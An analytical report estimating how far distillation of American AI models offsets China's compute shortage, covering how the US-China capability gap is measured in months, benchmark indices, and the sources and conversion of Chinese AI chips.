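# Estimating how much distillation offsets hardware constraints in AI development

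## What the estimates try to measure, and the terms they use

Companies in the United States and China develop most of the world's leading AI models. The American companies have far more computing power, yet the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only months. One common explanation is distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. On this account, Chinese developers learn from American models to make up for the chips they cannot get. Several analysts have tried to estimate how much of the chip shortage this offsets.

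The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, estimates that the top American developers have about 16 times the computing power of their Chinese counterparts. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, that advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past. The measured lead is about half as long. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, finds that Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average, and 80,000 Hours, in *China's AI runs on American chips*, gives six and a half.

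Distillation, good engineering, or methods that Chinese researchers learned from American work may explain why the lag is shorter than the expected 13 months. That expectation may also have been too high, in which case there is less to explain.

The frontier is the set of the most capable models at a given date. The observed gap is the number of months since American models first scored what the best Chinese model scores now. The compute ratio, R, is the leader's computing power divided by the follower's. On IFP's figures, R is about 16.

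### Why computing power matters

"Compute" means the computing power used to develop or run AI. People measure it in arithmetic operations, chips or money.

Training a language model begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, much of it from the public internet. All later training is called post-training. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), singles out two parts of post-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In fine-tuning, the model imitates good solutions. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the training software adjusts it according to how well it did. For example, a model might try the same programming problem dozens of times while automatic tests mark each attempt, and the software then makes the approaches that passed more likely.

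Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computing power because the model has to write out every attempt, including the failures. American firms now use more than half of their computing resources for techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

A lot of compute also goes into models that nobody outside the company will ever use. Researchers need trial runs to find out whether an idea works, and whether it still works at a larger scale. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch puts most of AI companies' compute spending under experiments, and adds that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI likewise spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs. (Two claims of "more than half" can both be true, since plenty of experiments are presumably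 experiments in reinforcement learning.)

Every answer a chatbot gives customers also uses chip time, so a company with too few chips has to slow its service down or turn people away. The Chinese startup Moonshot AI publicly acknowledged complaints about slow service after it released its model Kimi K2 in July 2025, and DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model to avoid similar trouble, according to Mint's article *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*.

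Part of the Chinese shortage comes from American export controls, which date from October 2022. They restrict China's purchases of advanced AI chips and of the equipment for making them, and they limit Chinese designers' use of leading contract manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC, according to Heim's *Chinese AI Will Match America's*. Since December 2024 they have also covered the fast memory that AI chips need. In January 2026 Washington loosened the controls by reopening a path for sales of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), but 80,000 Hours reports that Beijing told its companies to hold off buying. For years Chinese companies could also legally rent, in data centres abroad, the same chips that they could not import. Under a rule of 16 November 2026, exporters now need a licence to supply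 a data centre anywhere in the world that will give companies based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than the equivalent of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Rented chips could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026, according to an IFP figure cited in Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

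Heim compares chips to production lines. A company with few of them can still build one flagship product, but it cannot make as many products or sell them as widely, so the controls limit a whole industry more than they limit any single training run. Limited capital also contributes to the shortage, according to Kyle Chan's written testimony to the House select committee on China, so American policy does not explain the whole 16-fold ratio.

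### How distillation works

In distillation, a model called the student learns from a stronger model called the teacher. The developer first collects prompts, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks, chosen for the skills the student lacks. Software then sends the prompts to the teacher, usually through its API (the interface that paying customers' programs use to reach a model), and stores the responses. Some responses are wrong, some duplicate each other, and some would teach the student bad habits, so the developer filters them by checking the mathematics against known results, running the code, and discarding what fails. Finally, training software adjusts the student to make it more likely to produce the teacher's response to each prompt.

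Distillation can be done on a small scale. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and put together 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to train Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Reuters reported this after reviewing more than 300 Chinese documents, in an article The Straits Times ran as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because the developer pays for an expensive answer once and can then reuse it.

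The word "distillation" had a narrower meaning when researchers at Google introduced the technique in 2015, for image and speech recognition. A language model does not directly choose its next word. It computes a probability for every word (strictly, every token, a word or piece of a word) and then draws one. Suppose the teacher has written "the reaction gives off" and assigns 60% to "heat", 25% to "energy" and the rest to other words. In the original form of distillation the student learns from all of those numbers. If p(w) is the teacher's probability for a word w and q(w) the student's, training reduces the sum

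−Σ p(w) log q(w)

over all words, and that sum is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. A student that has only the text sees the single word "heat", and training reduces −log q("heat"). On average over many draws the two quantities are equal, so text alone would eventually carry the same information. It takes many more examples to do it.

Chinese developers can usually distil closed American models only from the text those models produce. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published by Interconnects, explains that APIs do not expose the information the original technique requires, and that what people now call distillation is better described as training on synthetic data. An experiment in which the student saw the teacher's probabilities therefore tests a more favourable situation than the one these developers face.

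The teacher's text can also include more or less of the work behind an answer. Recent models write out a long chain of intermediate reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. If the answer to a hard mathematics problem is 204, a student trained on the answer alone has one number to imitate, while a student that also trains on the trace has hundreds of steps, including attempts the teacher abandoned. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* notes that reasoning is among the most expensive capabilities to develop. A collection of traces lets a developer imitate the result without repeating the original training.

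American companies have responded by hiding the traces, but how much this protects them depends on the task. ChinaTalk points out that when a model works as a programming agent, the customer can still see its actions (the files it edits, the tests it runs) even when its reasoning is hidden. Chinese developers can train on those actions, check the code by running it, and continue with their own reinforcement learning.

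Distillation cannot replace all of a developer's compute. The student still needs pre-training, or someone else's pre-trained model to start from. Reinforcement learning at scale also requires the student's own attempts, and Interconnects stresses that another model's attempts cannot substitute for them. Distillation saves work in two ways that are easy to confuse. First, the American company's servers generate the data, which frees the Chinese company's chips for other uses. Second, the outputs reflect skills that the teacher acquired through costly trial and error, much of which the student can skip. Interconnects calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute", which describes the first saving well, but the second is harder to measure in chips.

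The term "distillation" also has loose boundaries. CNAS counts it as distillation when a developer uses an American model to clean a dataset or to grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. The student doesn't need to imitate the teacher's text in either case, so estimates based on imitation experiments omit these uses, even though they may be very valuable. For example, while simple arithmetic is easy to grade, it takes a very capable model to judge whether an agent has correctly converted an entire codebase from one programming language to another.

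### Licensed and covert distillation

Most distillation is routine. Google makes its smaller Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, as Toner (2026) explains in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, and outside researchers commonly distil commercial models for their studies. Google Cloud and OpenAI sell distillation as a service, as Wildeford notes in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*.

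The American companies object to others collecting their models' outputs without permission to build a competitor. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service both restrict that use. Anthropic alleges that three Chinese firms ran more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, cautions in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that such counts are the providers' own allegations and have not been independently verified. SCSP distinguishes adversarial from legitimate distillation by whether it was authorised. Chinese officials defended distillation to their American counterparts as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property.

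The distinction between authorised and unauthorised distillation is legal and contractual. A student model learns the same from a given answer whether the developer obtained it under a research agreement or through a false account. Authorisation therefore doesn't affect how much compute a given quantity of data saves, though it greatly affects what a government or a company could take away.

### Fast-following

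Distillation is one part of fast-following, a term that covers all the advantages of coming second. The other advantages are copied methods, data that has become cheaper, and the knowledge that something is possible.

That last advantage can be large. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that the launch of ChatGPT in 2022 convinced DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, that language models were a good bet. A source told its author that the company would probably be working on self-driving cars otherwise. Methods also spread between developers. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several others produced their own within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. ChinaTalk says American companies pay a premium for new datasets and for the practice environments in which models do reinforcement learning, which suppliers then often sell more widely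 and far more cheaply some months later. ChinaTalk calls all of this "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding behind one another, and includes theft and gossip in the term.

Whether any of this narrows the gap depends on who else benefits. Epoch AI points out that if a new technique doubles the productivity of both sides' compute, a tenfold difference in compute remains tenfold. Both sides can copy methods, since American researchers read Chinese papers and many Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download. Distillation helps the trailing side more, because a company at the frontier has no stronger outside model to learn from. That is a good reason for analysts to consider distillation separately, but it does not show that distillation has a larger effect than copying methods.

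### What "how much" can mean

A counterfactual is the situation that would have held had one condition been different. To estimate how much distillation helps Chinese developers, an analyst has to compare the real world with a counterfactual one in which they did not have it, which nobody can observe. CNAS describes an experiment that would settle the question, in which the same Chinese model is trained twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without. Outsiders have neither the starting model nor the data, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Test scores are a poor substitute because they don't show why a model does well. Chinese models come closest to American ones in areas such as programming, and CNAS concedes that this could mean either that programming skill is easy to extract or that Chinese companies put their scarce resources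 there.

The result of the comparison can take three forms. The first is the number of months recovered, which is the gap without distillation minus the observed gap. The second is the distillation multiplier, D, which is how many times as much compute a developer would need to reach the same capability without distillation. The third is the share of the gap closed, which is the months recovered divided by the gap without distillation.

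IFP's estimate has been reported in all three forms. ChinaTalk gives it as about 6.5 months, and 80,000 Hours as roughly half the gap, comparable to four times as many chips. These figures agree if every doubling of the compute ratio adds the same number of months to the gap. A 16-fold ratio is four doublings, so a 13-month gap comes to 3.25 months per doubling, and 6.5 months is two doublings, or a factor of four. Under the same assumption, closing a share s of the gap at compute ratio R is equivalent to multiplying compute by D = R^s.

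Changing conditions affect the three forms differently. If R were 100, a multiplier of four would close only 30% of the gap. If the frontier moved twice as fast, the same multiplier would be worth half as many months, but the share would not change. Hindustan Times cites Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft as saying "the gap would almost double". The number of months this represents depends on the starting gap. The newspaper starts from an observed gap of three to six months, so distillation is worth somewhat less than that.

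A share of the gap is also different from a share of Chinese progress. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, strongly disputes that Chinese developers depend on distillation, and calls it useful but far from the primary driver of their progress. That could well be true even if IFP is right, since Chinese models have improved over several years and the estimate concerns about six months. Beren is also arguing about what would happen if American companies cut off access from now on. This differs from a counterfactual in which access had never existed, because developers would keep what their models had already learned through distillation.

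The estimate depends just as much on what the analyst removes. An analyst might remove only covert collection, leaving Chinese developers whatever they can get by permission, or might remove all training on American models' outputs, or every kind of fast-following. Suppose two analysts agree on all the facts, including an observed gap of 6.5 months and a rate of 3.25 months per doubling, and on what would happen in each case. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

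| What Chinese developers lose | Gap that would result | Months recovered | Share of gap closed | Equivalent multiple of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert distillation only | 9.75 months | 3.25 | 33% | 2 |
| All distillation from American models | 11.4 months | 4.9 | 43% | 2.8 |
| All fast-following | 13 months | 6.5 | 50% | 4 |

An analyst who advises on closing fraudulent accounts would use the top row and report that copying from America is equivalent to having twice the chips. Someone who wants to know how Chinese AI would do without an American frontier to follow would use the bottom row and report four times the chips. In a newspaper, the two figures would look like a dispute over evidence, although they measure different things.

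Some of the published disagreement probably comes from differences in definition. ChinaTalk suspects that the true figure is somewhat above IFP's 6.5 months because it counts drafting as a whole. It also describes IFP's estimate as one of adversarial, or covert, distillation, while 80,000 Hours just says "distillation". An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason that Chinese models have narrowed the gap, and two people familiar with Chinese developers replied that it was only one factor among several. Both could be right, since one of several factors can also be the main one. Toner's view conflicts with the official's under any definition, because she thinks distillation is unlikely to be the primary factor in Chinese fast-following.

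Once an analyst has settled on a counterfactual, the estimate proceeds in this order:

1. Measure the observed gap in months.
2. Measure the compute ratio.
3. Convert the ratio into the delay that it should cause.
4. Find out how much compute distillation saves, and how much distillation has taken place.
5. Turn the saving into months and compare the result with the observed gap.
6. Change one condition, such as chip supply or access to American models, and work out the gap again.

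## Measuring how far Chinese models trail American ones

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks. To convert a gap in benchmark scores into months, an analyst needs a dated history of American scores. The observed, backward-looking gap is the time since an American model first reached the best Chinese model's score. The forward-looking gap is the time Chinese models will need to reach the best American model's current score. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the forward-looking gap is more uncertain because it is a forecast.

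### A worked example

This table lists a few models with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one number.

| Release date | Model | Country | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | US | 150.0 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | US | 153.5 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | US | 157.7 |
| 7 April 2026 | GLM-5.1 | China | 149.9 |
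| 20 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | China | 151.6 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | US | 159.4 |

On 19 April 2026 the best Chinese model was GLM-5.1. The first American model to reach its score was GPT-5, so the backward-looking gap was 8.4 months. The next day Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6, whose score was first reached by an American model with Gemini 3 Pro. The gap fell to five months, although K2.6 scored less than two points higher than GLM-5.1. After that the gap grew by one day each day, and it would keep growing until a better Chinese model was released.

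American releases immediately change the forward-looking gap, but not the backward-looking one. scaling01 estimates that Moonshot gains 13.8 ECI points a year. At that pace, Moonshot would have needed 5.3 months from the release of Kimi K2.6 to reach GPT-5.4 Pro. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the wait rose to 6.7 months.

Rankings change even more. Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K3, ranked third in the world in July 2026 on the index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth behind new American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The model had not become worse, and its backward-looking gap had grown only by those two months.

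Capabilities inside the companies presumably grow more smoothly than their release dates suggest. Counting from Gemini 3 Pro, which is slightly better than Kimi K2.6, makes the gap too short, because American developers probably passed Kimi's level before that model's release in November. Counting from GPT-5, which is slightly worse than Kimi, gives 8.4 months, which is too long. One way to allow for this is to draw a straight line between the two American models, which suggests that American developers reached Kimi's level in late September 2025 and puts the gap at 6.8 months. scaling01 prefers to fit a trend line through each country's best models and measure the distance between the lines, but acknowledges that this can hide a real break in the trend.

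For Kimi K3, scaling01 calculated a backward-looking gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months by comparing it with neighbouring models, and 6.1 months from the trend lines. The forward-looking gap was much longer. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and the Chinese trend line would reach its level 11 months later (with an uncertainty range of about 9 to 14 months). Projecting the trends of Moonshot and Z.ai separately shortened this to a little under nine months. The ECI scores for both Kimi K3 and Mythos Preview were scaling01's own estimates. The two gaps would be equal if both countries improved at the same steady pace. They differ because Mythos was a large step up, and the backward-looking gap will not reflect that step until Chinese models approach Mythos's level.

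### Epoch's comparisons

The ECI has a good reputation. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, notes that some people in the field consider it the most reliable single measure of AI progress. It uses item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D, which is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope s, which is how sharply scores rise around that point. The expected score is

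1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Epoch fits all these numbers at once so that the formula reproduces the test results as closely as possible. A model that gets 60% on a very hard benchmark can therefore rank above one that gets 90% on an easy one, and a model can be ranked without being tested on every benchmark. The units are arbitrary.

For each day since 2023 on which both countries have a score, Epoch AI finds the best Chinese model and calculates how long ago the leading American model was last at or below its level. Epoch treats scores within one point of each other as equal. The average gap is seven months. The longest was 14 months, which ended in May 2024 when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, and the shortest was four. Epoch's data for this comparison end in December 2025. No Chinese model had by then passed OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, so the gap was about eight months.

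Epoch's estimate of seven months averages the gap over every day, including the periods between Chinese releases when the gap is growing. Analysts who calculate the gap on the day of a big Chinese release are therefore almost certain to get a lower figure.

Epoch AI has more recent data comparing open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed, so the gap between open and closed models is roughly the gap between the two countries. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open models have lagged the closed frontier by four months on average, or eight ECI points. In an earlier edition of the comparison, it reported a lag of three months, or about seven points.

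The four-month estimate depends on a generous rule. Epoch resamples its benchmark results many times, recalculates every score, and counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the resamples. According to Epoch's method notes in *Open models lag closed models by 4 months*, the gap would be six months if the open model's central score had to match the closed model's.

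A six-month lag also fits the eight-point gap better. By scaling01's estimate, OpenAI has been gaining about 14 points a year, and at that pace eight points take nearly seven months. Epoch compares the gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, measures how long individual American leads lasted. An open model took 8.5 months, until May 2025, to match OpenAI's o1-preview. Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time has roughly halved with each generation of models. I would not rely on the halving, since it is based on a handful of model pairs and on benchmarks they chose partly by taste, but their latest figures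 are close to those from the ECI.

### Government evaluations

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing centre, tests Chinese models itself. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones, and that November it reported the same of Kimi K2 Thinking, then the best Chinese model it had tested. Its most detailed measurement of the lag is of DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April 2026, which CAISI (2026) placed about eight months behind the frontier.

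CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, giving the five fields equal weight. It used a simpler version of Epoch's formula, in which the chance of solving a task depends only on the model's capability minus the task's difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving. The closest American match was GPT-5, which was eight months old.

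The British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), looked only at cybersecurity and found a shorter lag. It placed GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind closed models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025 (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). The two institutes roughly agree about DeepSeek V4 Pro, which UK AISI placed between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The lower end of the range comes from GLM-5.2, which came closest to Claude Opus 4.6, a model only 4.3 months older.

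### Readings from autumn 2026

The autumn figures are harder to reconcile. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Epoch had found a gap of six to seven months between GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, and Claude Opus 5.5. The article gives no scores or dates for the comparison, so it is unclear whether the months are counted back from GLM-5.3 or forward to Opus 5.5. It also cites Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months for open-weight models. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, with models from nearly every leading Western developer in between.

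Bloomberg Intelligence had reached the opposite conclusion in October, putting the best Chinese models 3% behind, a record low, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). The 3% gap was measured on one benchmark, LiveBench, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4.

A small gap in score can correspond to a long gap in time. In the worked example, Kimi K2.6 scored 5% less than GPT-5.5 Pro and was at least five months behind. Converting the LiveBench figure into time would require finding when an American model first scored 81.1. Confusion between the two kinds of gap may explain part of a disagreement that Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) described in June. According to Stanford's AI Index, Chinese models had largely erased the American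 advantage in quality, while David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, put the American lead at six to nine months.

### What could make these figures wrong

Developers can tune their models to well-known benchmarks, for instance by training on tasks that closely resemble the test. If Chinese developers do this more than American ones, the gap looks smaller than it is. V4 Pro trailed American models by two months on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but by eight months on CAISI's tests. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, and two of them were not public.

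Tuning need not account for all six months of that difference, because a developer can also just leave out the tests on which its model does badly. American companies tune as well. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* calls subtle tuning standard across the industry and says many companies buy training data for whichever benchmarks they are behind on. A trailing company is behind on more of them, which is a reason to expect somewhat more tuning in China, but it's weak evidence about the amount. (Training on an American model's answers might also raise test scores more than it raises general ability, which a later section takes up.)

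CAISI's figure could also be too high, because CAISI gave every model the same token budget on multi-step tasks. The blogger gleech finds that several Chinese models use far more tokens to do the same work, so a fixed budget might cut them off early.

A more direct test is to give models tasks they cannot have seen. gleech compared scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, an American mathematics contest with new problems every year. Human contestants did slightly better in 2025, but scores fell by an average of 21% for seven Chinese models and 10% for twelve Western ones. A difference that large would occur by chance about 9% of the time. It shrank when gleech repeated the comparison with data from two other groups, to 19% against 16% with one and almost nothing with the other. gleech guesses that the true gap is more like 12 months. The direction is plausible, but the contest results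 are not enough to support a number that specific, and the models are from 2025 or earlier.

The gap also varies a lot between subjects. These are some of CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and two American models:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
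| Translating software between programming languages (PortBench) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Cybersecurity (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

DeepSeek appears to have nearly caught up when judged only by its mathematics scores, partly because the models' scores are so close to 100% that the test can barely separate them. Kimi K3's results vary even more by task. It beat the best American models at designing web pages in tests by the evaluator Arena, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. It never took full control of a target in 41 attempts at exploiting browser flaws, while the strongest American models did so in about 20.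 The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so these results compare what the models can do, and customers would get less help from the American ones.

How an index weights different subjects can affect the measured gap more than anything about the models. scaling01 used the Artificial Analysis index instead of the ECI and found a gap of only 1.2 to 1.6 months for Kimi K3, or 2.9 months from trend lines. At the time, more than half of that index's weight was on agent tasks and short programming problems, which Chinese developers have concentrated on.

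Artificial Analysis revised its index in the autumn, and Chinese models did worse on some of the tests it added, including one for how often a model makes things up. Part of the 18-point difference in November therefore comes from the new tests, so comparing it with the July scores does not measure a decline.

Even a small revision to the scores can widen or narrow the measured gap considerably. In Epoch's table from the end of 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 and o3 scored 146.8. In the spring 2026 table, they score 146.5 and 147.3. Epoch's rule treats them as equal because they are now within a point of each other, so the next American step up is GPT-5. The gap on 1 December 2025 is therefore 7.5 months with the old scores and 3.8 months with the new ones.

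### Models that companies hold back

All these measurements date models by their release, but companies may finish a model long before they release it. GPT-4 was ready 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, as they assume, 114 days passed before the public could use a related model, Claude Fable 5. These delays affect the gap only if they differ between the two countries. Chinese companies sometimes wait too, and DeepSeek reportedly did because it lacked the chips to serve customers. scaling01 thinks that more thorough safety testing in America could add another month.

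Kimi K3 performed about as well as American models from February and March 2026, so today's gap should include the delay before those models were released, not the whole Mythos delay. The Mythos delay will matter only once Chinese models reach Mythos's level.

Whether to make the correction depends on the purpose. Completion dates are right for comparing the observed gap with the delay a chip shortage should cause, because a shortage affects when a company can finish training a model. Release dates make more sense for studying imitation, because outsiders usually can't distil a model before its developer lets them use it.

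### A range for late 2026

A defensible range for the backward-looking gap in general capability in late 2026 is five to nine months, and the best single figure is six or seven. The low end is appropriate when comparing release dates on a broad index soon after a strong Chinese release. The high end is CAISI's estimate of eight months plus one month for models held back from release. Tuning, unseen tasks and delayed releases all probably make the measured gap too small, so the upper half of the range is a better guide to performance on unfamiliar work.

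The choice of measure matters for the estimate of distillation because any error in the observed gap causes an equal error in the estimate. If the chip shortage alone should cause a lag of 13 months, an observed gap of five months leaves eight months to attribute to distillation and other factors, while a gap of nine months leaves four.

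## Measuring how much less computing power Chinese developers have

The expected lag of 13 months depends on a compute ratio of about 16, but published ratios for the United States and China range from 5 to 100, mostly because analysts measure different things. Some compare countries and others compare companies, and they may count chips in use, chips made in a year, or money.

The most useful comparison for estimating distillation's effect is between the companies that develop the leading models. An analyst counts the chips of each type that a company owns or rents, leaves out those it uses for other business, and converts the rest to a common unit.

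### Converting chips to a common unit

The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, which is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, report that the H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI training. Huawei's Ascend 910C, the leading Chinese chip when they wrote, can perform 752 trillion, so it counts as 0.76 H100-equivalents.

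| Chip | Trillion operations a second | H100-equivalents by arithmetic speed | H100-equivalents by memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 1 | 1 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 2.28 | 2.42 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 376 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 752 | 0.76 | 0.97 |

These speeds are upper limits. By rated speed, 100,000 910Cs equal 76,000 H100s. In DeepSeek's tests, though, the 910C reached about 60% of the H100's performance, which would make them equal to perhaps 60,000. The test result is also open to interpretation. Blablová and Rahman take it to mean 60% of the H100's rated speed, or 593 trillion operations a second. But H100s only reach 700 to 750 trillion in practice, so on that reading a 910C would have about 0.8 times the speed of an H100 in actual use.

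The right conversion also depends on what the chips are used for. The 910C nearly matches the H100 in memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip moves data between its memory and its processors. This speed matters most when a model handles long inputs or writes long answers. Training on thousands of chips also depends on the links between them, and the 910C's links have only 60% of the bandwidth of the H100's. Developers also complain that Huawei's software crashes often and is poorly documented. ByteDance and Tencent therefore planned to run models for customers on Huawei chips and keep their Nvidia chips for training. The Huawei chips still help with training indirectly by freeing Nvidia chips from other work.

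Suppose, using invented numbers, that a Chinese developer owns 50,000 Ascend 910Cs and 40,000 old A100s, and rents 20,000 B200s abroad. If each 910C counts as 0.6 H100s, the developer has 30,000 + 12,600 + 45,500 = 88,100 H100-equivalents. An American rival with 1.5 million would have 17 times as much. If the analyst used 0.76 for the 910C, the ratio would be a little under 16. If the analyst kept 0.6 but left out the rented chips, it would be 35. Whether the analyst counts rented chips can therefore matter much more than the exact conversion factor.

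### Where Chinese developers get their chips

IFP estimates that the United States produces 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China. The gap in what each country can use is smaller, about tenfold by IFP's estimate, because Chinese companies also buy, smuggle and rent foreign chips.

**Legal imports.** Nvidia legally delivered about a million AI chips to China in 2024, according to Blablová and Rahman, while Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs. Nvidia had weakened most of its chips to meet export limits, so the total was worth fewer than a million H100-equivalents, though how many fewer depends on the mix of models. Supply has also been erratic. In April 2025 the US government began to require licences for the H20, one of the weakened chips, which froze orders, but it relented in July. In 2026, while Beijing discouraged purchases of the stronger H200, Chinese companies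 bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, normally used for gaming and design, that fall just under the limits, according to 80,000 Hours.

**Domestic production.** Huawei aimed to make 400,000 Ascend chips in 2025, equivalent to about 150,000 H100s if all were 910Bs or 300,000 if all were 910Cs. The main obstacle is manufacturing. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes most of Huawei's chips, reportedly has a yield (the share of chips that work) below 50%, while TSMC's is about 90% with a comparable process.

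For several years, Huawei's best source of chip dies (the bare pieces of silicon that do the computing) was TSMC, which made them for Chinese companies that were secretly buying for Huawei. Heim estimates the number at about three million, equivalent to a million H100s, and Blablová and Rahman estimate it at more than two million. At 0.38 H100s per die, two million dies would equal 760,000 H100s. Even this lower figure is at least two and a half times what Huawei hoped to produce in 2025.

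However, a die is useless without high-bandwidth memory, a fast memory that the export controls restrict. Chinese companies stockpiled it in 2024 after word of the restrictions leaked, and Heim thought in April 2025 that they had enough for a few years. But Chinese factories still make little of it. According to 80,000 Hours, only about 16% of the AI chips Huawei made in 2026 contain Chinese memory, and the rest depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. If those ran out and Chinese memory production stayed the same, Huawei's output would fall to about a sixth of its 2026 level.

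**Smuggling** is the hardest channel to measure because only the cases that investigators or journalists discover become public. Estimates for 2024 are in the tens of thousands of advanced chips. In the summer of 2025, Mint reported that a billion dollars' worth of banned chips had entered China since April. That would buy about 23,000 H100s at their original price of $44,000, though smugglers presumably charge more. A single network that 80,000 Hours describes moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth of chips, which would be fewer than 4,000 H100s at the same price.

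Enforcement seems to reduce the flow of AI hardware to China. Malaysia began requiring permits for AI chip exports after Washington threatened to restrict Malaysia's own supply, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%. Some of that trade was presumably legal, so the drop doesn't measure how much smuggling stopped.

**Rental abroad.** 80,000 Hours considers renting chips abroad the largest channel through which Chinese developers get American chips. Tencent has a deal to rent chips from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance runs a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway, but most of the rented capacity is in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers, which would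 hold about 2,400 chips at the usual eight per server.

Rented chips matter out of proportion to their number because they include Nvidia's newest models. The White House has asserted that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia GB300s in Thailand, according to IFP. Renting has been the least certain source of computing power since the new rental rules of November 2026. Tom's Hardware cites a report that Zhipu AI has already delayed releases for lack of chips.

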